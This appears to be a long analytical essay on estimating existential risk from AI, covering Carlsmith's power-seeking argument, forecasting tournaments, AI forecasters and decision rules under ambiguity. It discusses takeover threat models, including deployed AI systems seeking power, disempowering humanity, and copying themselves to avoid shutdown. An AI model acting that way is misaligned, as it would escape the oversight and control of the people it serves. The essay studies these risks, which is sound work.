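| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 90% | 65% | 30% |
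| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 95% | 80% | 20% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 95% | 50% | 98% |
| **Overall estimate** | **5%** | **65%** | **30%** | **0.5%** | **0.00002%** |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. He would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he reported that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, without revising the report's individual premises.

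He gave the third premise 40% because developers may struggle to control the goals of systems they don't fully understand, but strongly discouraging power-seeking in training may prevent much of it, and testing may catch many of the problems that remain. He also gave only 40% to complete disempowerment, because $1 trillion of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, and people might still regain control after a disaster of that size.

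Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable. Using low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. His replies under the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* give a wider range, from 0.1% to 40%.

The premises make it easier to see where the reviewers disagree. Kokotajlo and Thorstad are only 2 percentage points apart on whether anyone will be able to build such systems. Multiplying each reviewer's answers together gives totals that differ by a factor of about two million, and two premises account for most of that. Their answers differ by a factor of 750 on whether safe systems are much harder to build, and by a factor of 190 on whether power-seeking would lead to complete disempowerment.

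Thorstad's overall figure, about one in five million, has the same weakness as the one-in-a-billion estimate that Ord and colleagues discussed. If there were a 1% chance that his reasoning is badly wrong, and the risk in that case were 1%, the overall figure would rise to about one in 10,000.

### Do more steps make the answer too low?

Soares objects partly to how people choose the numbers in a chain of steps like Carlsmith's. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will keep each probability fairly near 50%. Three steps at 50% give 12.5%, and six give 1.6%, whatever the argument is about. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares worried that it explained much of Carlsmith's 5%.

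Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But people may not raise the later probabilities enough. Suppose three steps each have a 50% chance when considered alone, but all depend on how competently governments and companies behave. In an incompetent world each step has a 90% chance, in a competent world each has a 10% chance, and the two worlds are equally likely. Once one step has happened, the world is probably incompetent, so the second step has an 82% chance, and if that happens too, the third has an 89% chance. The correct result is 36.5%, almost three times the 12.5% you would get by using 50% for every step.

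Soares found some of this effect in his own answers. On a three-premise version of the argument, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick answers to all six premises multiplied to 69%. He thought the true figure was higher than either.

Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. His own answers to the three-premise version were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. But he had tried to make the versions agree and was used to thinking in six steps, so he didn't think their agreement protected much against bias. He also listed reasons why humanity might be fine, any one of which would be enough, and got a 95% chance of survival.

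Soares thought that last version repeated the problem, because catastrophe still required everything to go wrong. He wanted a list of things that all had to go right for humanity to survive. For example, people might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would leave only a 22.5% chance of survival. He offered these numbers to illustrate the method, not as his own estimates. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a later essay in which Soares treats the risk as a set of conditions, any one of which could cause a catastrophe.

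Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without having all three things on Soares's list. Suppose survival is certain with all three and has a 30% chance otherwise. The overall chance of survival is then 45.8%, about twice the figure from the list alone. An argument that survival requires many things can overstate the risk for the same reason that an argument with many steps to catastrophe can understate it.

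Carlsmith thinks that some events do require several unlikely things to happen, and that the right number of steps depends on the subject. For example, it makes sense to multiply probabilities when estimating the chance that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thinks an AI catastrophe requires at least that people build the relevant systems, that alignment is difficult, and that people fail to deal with that difficulty. He didn't think scenarios outside his six premises, such as alignment being easy but people making a mess of it anyway, accounted for more than half of the risk.

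He was less sure which common causes link the steps. The difficulty of alignment has no obvious physical connection to when AGI arrives. But if Yudkowsky turned out to be right about one, that would be a reason to trust him more on the other.

In the comments under the draft report, Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger pointed out that an estimate of 5% means being 95% sure that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed very confident to him. Gregory Lewis, the physician who recommends reporting resilience, replied that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. He added that listing several fairly plausible routes to an outcome can also mislead, by making the outcome seem almost certain.

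The number of premises explains only a small part of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares's total changed by 8 percentage points when he went from three premises to six, but on the same three premises he got 77% and Carlsmith got 5%. They disagree most about whether dangerous AI systems, once deployed, would disempower humanity. Soares put the probability at 95% and Carlsmith at 20%.

Much of that gap comes from how they expect people to respond to a serious accident. Soares thinks people would ignore the warning, as he believes they did with Covid-19, which cost trillions of dollars without leading to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had led to a strong reaction against nuclear power. If an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone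 could stop it, he would expect research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that a disaster like that might change people's minds, but doubted that it would happen, because few AI systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone.

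## What the forecasting record shows about these estimates

Soares and Carlsmith have both explained their numbers at length, and a reader who can't choose between their arguments might look at track records instead. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, but several groups have made dated forecasts about AI since 2022, and some of those dates have passed. If the forecasters who did well also agreed about the risk of catastrophe, their estimate would deserve extra weight.

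### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose a forecaster correctly assigns a 1% chance to each of many unrelated events. The chance that none of n events happens is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches 299. So it takes about 300 forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the events happen. If the true probability is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. The number needed is roughly three divided by the probability.

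If exactly one of 300 forecast events happens, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still runs from less than 0.01% to 1.8%. A forecaster who gave each event a 0.1% chance and one who gave each a 1% chance could both still be right.

Evidence can reveal that an estimate is too low much faster than it can reveal that one is too high. If a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of 20 unrelated events and one of them happens, others can reasonably doubt her estimates, because that result had only a 2% chance if they were right. A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 0.1% can make hundreds of forecasts before anyone has good grounds to doubt them.

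These figures are for unrelated events. Questions about AI are rarely unrelated, so 300 of them might amount to far fewer than 300 tests.

### The 2022 tournament

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). His remedy was to ask for measurable forecasts with deadlines, but this works badly for distant catastrophes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) that feedback on accuracy comes slowly and that good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. They propose scoring people partly on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments when there is no outcome to score.

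The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with both Karger and Tetlock, used this method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They made forecasts, then revised them over four stages while working in teams. The organisers offered prizes for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. For the long-run questions, they rewarded participants for predicting the others' answers.

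The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The superforecasters were less sceptical about smaller disasters, giving a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Part of their doubt was therefore about whether AI could kill everyone, including people in very remote places.

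Waiting until 2100 would hardly help to choose between the two groups' estimates. If humanity survives, survival would favour 0.38% over 3% by odds of only 1.03 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 110 such centuries.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. He guessed that about half of the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become this century. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. They gave their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

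There are reasons to distrust both medians. About 42% of the experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and some experts may have been reluctant to stray far from them. In a separate sample of the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% when the question was asked in one format and about one in 15 million in another. Some participants also complained that others gave careless answers, such as one person's forecast that an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050.

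### What happened to the short-range questions

By 2025, the outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, covering AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups had badly underestimated AI, giving low probabilities to what actually happened.

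| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the probability of all four occurring would be one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about one in 500 by the experts', which would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected in 2022, so they may be closer to one surprise than to four. Each result on its own favours the experts by a factor of between 2 and 4.

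Experts had no overall advantage in accuracy over superforecasters. Both groups expected climate technology to advance much faster than it did, and experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Across all 38 questions, the best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

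Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. Yet the typical participant couldn't beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. That makes the rules useless for estimating extinction risk, since assuming no change would rule extinction out.

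The organisers also checked whether accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero for every risk they examined. This doesn't show that short-range skill is irrelevant. Scores based on 38 questions contain a lot of luck, and the participants had similar scores to begin with, both of which push a measured correlation towards zero. But the tournament doesn't support the claim that the best forecasters think AI is either safe or dangerous.

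### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute held a smaller and more intensive debate, which it called an adversarial collaboration because people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, began with a median estimate of 0.10% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Eleven concerned participants began with a median of 25%. The concerned participants were all experts, recruited through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

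After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The Institute also found that each group could summarise the other's case well. However, a commenter on its post noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares makes a similar argument.

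The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics who were unmoved by theoretical arguments said a real demonstration would affect them. Concerned participants would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

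Even so, the Institute calculated that resolving one of the top cruxes would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only 1.2 points. Resolving topics that people often argue about, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, would narrow it less.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Someone whose estimate is 0.12% can't also think there is more than a 1.2% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 10%, because 1.2% of 10% is 0.12%. So if an alarming answer to a question would convert a sceptic, she must think that answer very unlikely. She expects to remain a sceptic, while the other side expects her to be proved wrong. The Institute similarly argues that if one question could be expected to remove most of the disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less.

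McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for better questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 candidates. The concerned participants in the collaboration mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and in AI systems caught seeking power. An answer that satisfied one group might therefore not change the other's view.

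Extending the deadline reduced the disagreement far more than debate did. Over the next thousand years, and for a wider set of outcomes that included very low human well-being and major falls in population, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm and the concerned group gave 40%. The groups also gave similar median probabilities, 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

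The sceptics' 0.12% is a poor summary of how safe they think AI is, since many of them called their own estimates worryingly high. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. Short-range forecasts can partly test the sceptics' assumption, because it would be some evidence against it if AI keeps changing faster than they expect.

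### How the estimates moved with AI progress

The Institute now asks similar questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, whose answers the Institute compares with those of superforecasters and the public. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years.

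The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Institute has also published the experts' estimates that assume neither scenario.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
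|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The experts' figure for rapid progress is as high as many of the numbers that alarmed the public in September 2026, but it covers different outcomes. It includes a catastrophe that kills a billion people and leaves the rest in control of their future, and excludes a bloodless AI takeover. Experts who expected less danger from rapid progress often thought smaller disasters would come first and force governments to act.

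Forecasts of AI progress are relevant to the risk because of the difference between the scenarios, and these forecasts have repeatedly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Most forecasters on the panel expected that by the end of 2026, AI systems would complete software tasks that take a person three hours with 80% reliability. AI systems reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

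Todd, who joined the panel, was more optimistic about AI than most, but his forecast was still too low. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof.

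Todd believes very powerful AI may arrive soon and chose which forecasts to discuss, so his list isn't a random sample. But forecasters made the same error on the tournament's questions, which were fixed in 2022. Not everything moved faster than predicted, though. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have had little effect on economic growth or employment by now.

The people who forecast AI progress best had often taken the possibility of very rapid change seriously for years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the reviewer who put the risk in Carlsmith's argument at 65%, published a scenario in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described chatbots that would write notes to themselves while reasoning and then develop into agents. According to *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), the scenario's technical predictions held up, but its predictions about politics, geopolitics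 and culture mostly didn't. That is a strong record for one person, and it supports his judgment of what AI will be able to do. But his 65% also depends on a 95% chance that dangerous systems, once they had caused great damage, would go on to disempower humanity. That chance depends heavily on how governments and companies would respond, and the scenario's predictions were weakest in this area.

The panel also forecast the chance of smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public said 35%, so superforecasters are not generally less worried about AI than experts.

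Even a well-defined question can be awkward to score. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

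### AI systems as forecasters

Human forecasters get tired, and surveying them repeatedly is expensive. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which Tetlock's AI forecasters estimate the chances of disasters of different sizes. Each week, four leading AI models search the web, read what they find and submit probabilities with short explanations (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The headline figure is the median of the four probabilities.

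*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the median forecast from AI models of the chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity. On 10 September, that median was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures were two to three times those of the human experts, who had given 2% and 5% a few months earlier. Forecasts also varied between models. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Harford, in his October column, puts the estimate for 2050 at less than 5%, so it may have dropped after one of the weekly updates.

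The main reason to take these numbers seriously is that AI systems have become good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026 they reached rough parity with superforecasters on the Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, meaning that the two are statistically indistinguishable (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In a Metaculus tournament that summer, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck. The professionals beat a team of all 274 bots by about 12 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

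This record is no more relevant to extinction than a superforecaster's record on elections. Like human forecasters, the models have also underestimated AI progress. Some of AIRO's most interesting forecasts are conditional. For example, if AI capabilities in March 2027 are at the upper quartile of what each model expects, the estimated risk by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42. Alexander reports that when the Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

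Repeating the forecasts every week doesn't provide more tests. Each year AIRO will produce about 50 estimates of the risk by 2100, but there will be only one outcome to check them against. Its forecasts of a catastrophe within 12 months are also hard to test. If the annual risk is 0.01%, as it forecasts, it would take about 30,000 independent years to have a 95% chance of seeing a catastrophe.

### Why 241 models can agree without adding evidence

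In November 2026, Kauk questioned a much larger group of 241 models from 33 developers, asking each model five times at each level of reasoning it offered. Their median answer was 10%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the AI researchers. If the models' errors were independent, the average of 241 answers would have a standard error of only 0.3 points, making it several times more precise than an ordinary opinion poll's estimate of support for a party.

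The errors in these estimates are very unlikely to be independent. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of r, averaging n estimates is as informative as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For 241 models, that is about two independent estimates if r is 0.5, and still only about ten if r is 0.1. Nobody can measure r here, because that would require knowing the true risk.

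The narrow spread of the AI models' estimates doesn't show whether they understood the danger correctly, since they would agree just as closely if they had all absorbed the same published polls. Developers also train them to give measured answers to controversial questions, which may discourage estimates near 0% or 90%. Kauk warns that AI systems may be conveying a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

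Two of the study's results are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and price is a rough guide to capability. Estimates from newer models also varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points for models released before March 2026 and 3.4 for later ones. Kauk considers it possible that advanced models have more information about their own capabilities. They may also have been trained on more of the same published estimates, or in more similar ways. Developers could test these explanations by training a model without those estimates and asking it the same question.

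AIRO has a milder version of this problem. Its models choose their own sources, but a search for AI risk will turn up the surveys, the tournament and the expert panel. If AIRO's figures and the panel's converge over the next few years, that could be because the models used the panel's reports or the panelists read AIRO's.

### What a correction for speed would change

In all these records, the forecasters' clearest error was expecting AI to improve too slowly. A reader can correct for this error and see how much the risk estimates change.

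The tournament asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI, or AI with a comparably large effect on the world, would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to about 1%. The first figure is lower than the 0.38% above because it comes from a separate survey. The increase is large, but 1% is still only a third of the AI experts' estimate without that assumption.

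The expert panel's estimates change in a similar way. Suppose one person held all of the panel's median views for 2100 and thought that progress would be either slow or rapid, with nothing in between. Her overall estimate of 5% would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress. If she raised that chance to 60% because of past errors, her overall estimate would rise to 6.8%. Even if she were certain of rapid progress, it would be only 10%.

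No question in these records has tested estimates of the chance of catastrophe once very capable AI exists. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration agreed that such AI would probably arrive by 2100, but their risk estimates still differed by 20 percentage points. Readers have good reason to distrust the superforecasters' timelines, but much less reason to multiply their risk estimates by the same factor.

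More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't. Either outcome will again be evidence about how well each group predicts the speed of AI progress.

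To check how well calibrated forecasters are about the danger itself, we would need many AI accidents large enough to be informative, and forecasts made beforehand. The panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage is a start. But the median expert thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035. Combined with the 62% estimate, that implies only about a 31% chance of seeing the first one by 2035.

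## Rules for deciding when the probability is unresolved

Governments, companies and funders will have to make many decisions about AI before anyone can tell whose risk estimates were right. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without a settled probability, and these can lead to very different decisions.

The researcher with three models gives the pessimistic one a weight of 10%, the middle one 50% and the optimistic one 40%. Suppose she can adopt a safety measure that costs 1 unit and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 50 units. If the risk is p, the measure reduces the expected loss by 25p, which exceeds its cost when p is above 4%.

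| Model | Expected loss without the measure | Expected loss with it | Gain from adopting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic (0.1%) | 0.05 | 1.025 | −0.975 |
| Middle (10%) | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Pessimistic (90%) | 45 | 23.5 | 21.5 |

If she acts on the mean, 14.0%, she adopts the measure and expects to gain 2.5 units. If she acts on the geometric mean of odds, 2.6%, she declines it. If she has only the range from 0.1% to 90%, with no weights, she can't decide by expected value, because the measure loses at one end of the range and gains at the other. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" only if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set. Neither adopting nor declining the measure meets that condition.

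The next table shows the most she would pay to halve the risk under each of the rules.

| Rule | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|
| Expected value, using the geometric mean of odds | 0.6 |
| Expected value, using the mean | 3.5 |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, mild | 4.2 |
| Robust satisficing, if an expected loss of 10 is acceptable | 5.0 |
| Minimax regret | 11.3 |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, strong | 16.4 |
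| Maxmin expected utility | 22.5 |

Every rule in the table except the first favours the measure at a cost of 1, but only the last three favour it at a cost of 10.

### Expected value

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) dates the advice to choose the action with the highest expected value to the 1700s. The best-known defence of this advice is a theorem Leonard Savage published in 1954. He listed conditions that reasonable preferences should meet, and proved that anyone whose preferences meet them chooses as if they had exact probabilities and were maximising expected utility.

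The main weakness of expected value is that it depends on weights that may have little evidence behind them. A policy that looks best under someone's preferred estimate could be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. How much this matters depends on the decision. Without the pessimistic model, the researcher's mean would be 5.6%, and a measure costing 1 would still be worth buying. If it cost 3, the threshold would be 12%, and to justify buying it she would have to defend giving the pessimistic model a weight of at least 7.6%.

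### Maxmin and smooth ambiguity aversion

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989 for people who have a set of probabilities instead of one. The person finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set, then chooses the option for which that figure is highest. The researcher's worst case is a 90% risk. At that risk she expects to lose 23.5 with the measure and 45 without it, so she adopts it.

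Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, derived their rule from conditions on preferences. One condition is that a person who is indifferent between two options should consider choosing between them at random at least as good as either one. In Ellsberg's urn, someone may be indifferent between betting on blue and betting on yellow, which together make up two thirds of the marbles. If she tosses a coin to choose between them, her chance of winning is exactly one third, however many marbles are blue. Under maxmin she would rather toss the coin, because either bet alone might have no chance of winning.

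The trouble with maxmin is that only the worst case counts. The researcher would pay up to 22.5 units for a measure that saves only 3.5 on average. She might also have to choose between two plans that cost the same, each of which reduces the risk under only one model. The first cuts it from 10% to 1% if the middle model is right, and the second cuts it from 90% to 89% if the pessimistic model is right. Under maxmin she picks the second, although with her weights the first saves 45 times as much on average.

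Smooth ambiguity aversion is a compromise between maxmin and expected value. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the weights on the models but let a person dislike not knowing which model is right. She works out the expected utility of an option under each model, applies a function φ to each result, and takes the weighted average:

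V = w₁φ(U₁) + w₂φ(U₂) + … + wₙφ(Uₙ).

If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as using the mean. If φ bends downwards, models that predict worse outcomes count for more than their weights, and as the bend gets sharper, the choice approaches maxmin. The figures in the table use φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, with α = 0.01 for mild aversion and α = 0.1 for strong aversion.

Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who hears different probabilities of success from different experts. She may think there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed, but trust that 20% less than the known odds of a lottery, and so act more cautiously. Their model represents her beliefs (the weights) separately from her caution (φ), whereas under maxmin a wide set of probabilities could reflect either ignorance or caution.

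This separation requires the weights, so the rule doesn't help someone who has only a range. She also has to choose φ, and the amount she will pay differs by a factor of four between mild and strong aversion.

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) raises a further objection to both maxmin and smooth ambiguity aversion. People who follow such rules may let irrelevant past costs affect their choices, or refuse free information. The safety test described earlier shows how maxmin can lead someone to refuse free information. The researcher's estimate began at exactly 20%, and it widened to a range of 11% to 24% if the AI system passed the test and 0% to 43% if it failed.

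Suppose a decision-maker thinks a system is 20% likely to be dangerous, and that when she has a range of probabilities she acts on the highest. A dangerous system would certainly cause a loss of 50 units, and a safeguard costing 5.5 units would halve the chance of that loss. The safeguard is worth buying only if the probability of danger is above 22%, so she declines it. After a test, she would have a range whose top is above 22% whether the system passed or failed, so she would buy the safeguard either way. By her present estimate that purchase loses 0.5 units on average, so she would pay up to 0.5 units to avoid seeing the result of a free test.

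Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such refusals reflect a trade-off between information and the value of commitment. If the researcher could bind herself now not to buy the safeguard, seeing the test result would not harm her. Governments can rarely bind themselves like this, so the objection still partly applies to policy.

### Minimax regret

Savage also proposed minimax regret, in 1951. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available, given how the world turned out. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The researcher's largest possible regret is 0.975 if she adopts the measure (when the risk is 0.1%) and 21.5 if she declines it (when the risk is 90%), so she adopts it.

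This rule avoids maxmin's mistake with the two equally costly plans. She loses only 0.5 units compared with the second plan if she picks the first and the pessimistic model is right, but 4.5 compared with the first if she picks the second and the middle model is right. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, count it as an advantage that a disaster no option does much about can't determine the choice. They compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, with each cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they minimised the worst cost and 0.329 when they minimised the worst regret.

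Manski recommends minimax regret for climate policy. Several dozen groups run climate models, and no one has been able to show which model is best. Researchers usually combine the results into a single projection, but Manski and two colleagues treated each credible model as possibly correct. They looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, counting both the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming.

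A researcher who uses minimax regret still acts as if she had chosen a single probability. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows that, in a choice between a familiar policy and a new one, minimax regret leads to the same decision as taking the midpoint of the range for the new policy's value. The same algebra applies here. The midpoint of 0.1% and 90% is about 45%, and someone who was sure of a 45% risk would also give up as much as 11.3 units. The middle model has no influence on the decision, even though the researcher gives it half of her weight. Anderson and Zachary similarly complain that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few extreme scenarios.

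Adding an option that nobody chooses can also change the decision. Suppose the researcher considers a third option, speeding up AI development. It would bring benefits worth 22 units if the risk is 0.1%, but make the catastrophe certain if the risk would otherwise be 90%. The largest regret is now 26.5 for speeding up, 23.0 for the safety measure and 22.1 for doing nothing. She rejects speeding up, but switches from the safety measure to doing nothing because its largest regret is now the smallest of the three. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms can exploit this effect when a planner compares projects from several of them. A lobbyist could also exploit it by getting an extreme proposal onto an official list of options.

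### Robust satisficing

Researchers who study long-range planning speak of "deep uncertainty" when informed people can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities of its inputs. Many of them recommend looking for a policy that does well enough in a wide range of cases, instead of the best policy for one case. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines this idea, known as robust satisficing, as it appears in methods that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. In one application, Lempert and a colleague compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology across 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate.

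To use the rule, the researcher first sets the largest expected loss she will accept. If she sets it at 10 units, doing nothing is acceptable for any risk up to 20%, and the safety measure is acceptable for any risk up to 36%. She adopts the measure because it is acceptable over more of the range. If she sets the limit at 1 unit, doing nothing is acceptable for any risk up to 2%, but the measure itself causes a loss of 1 unit, so any risk above zero puts it over the limit. She then does nothing, so the stricter standard leads her to take fewer precautions.

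She also needs a way to measure how much of the range an option covers. Suppose a light policy is acceptable whenever the risk is below 10%, and a strict one whenever it is above 10%. The strict policy covers 89% of the range from 0.1% to 90% if every percentage point counts equally, but the light policy covers 68% of it if every doubling of the risk counts equally. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that such a measure is really a probability distribution. If it is, Savage's argument applies, and she could use the measure to calculate a single probability.

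Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply. If thin evidence calls for an imprecise credence, no single member of the set is the correct one, so measuring how many members support a policy doesn't measure how likely each member is to be right. They admit that this reply fails when the cases are possible states of the world, because exactly one of those is true. The researcher also thinks that exactly one of her models is right, so the reply is of little use to her.

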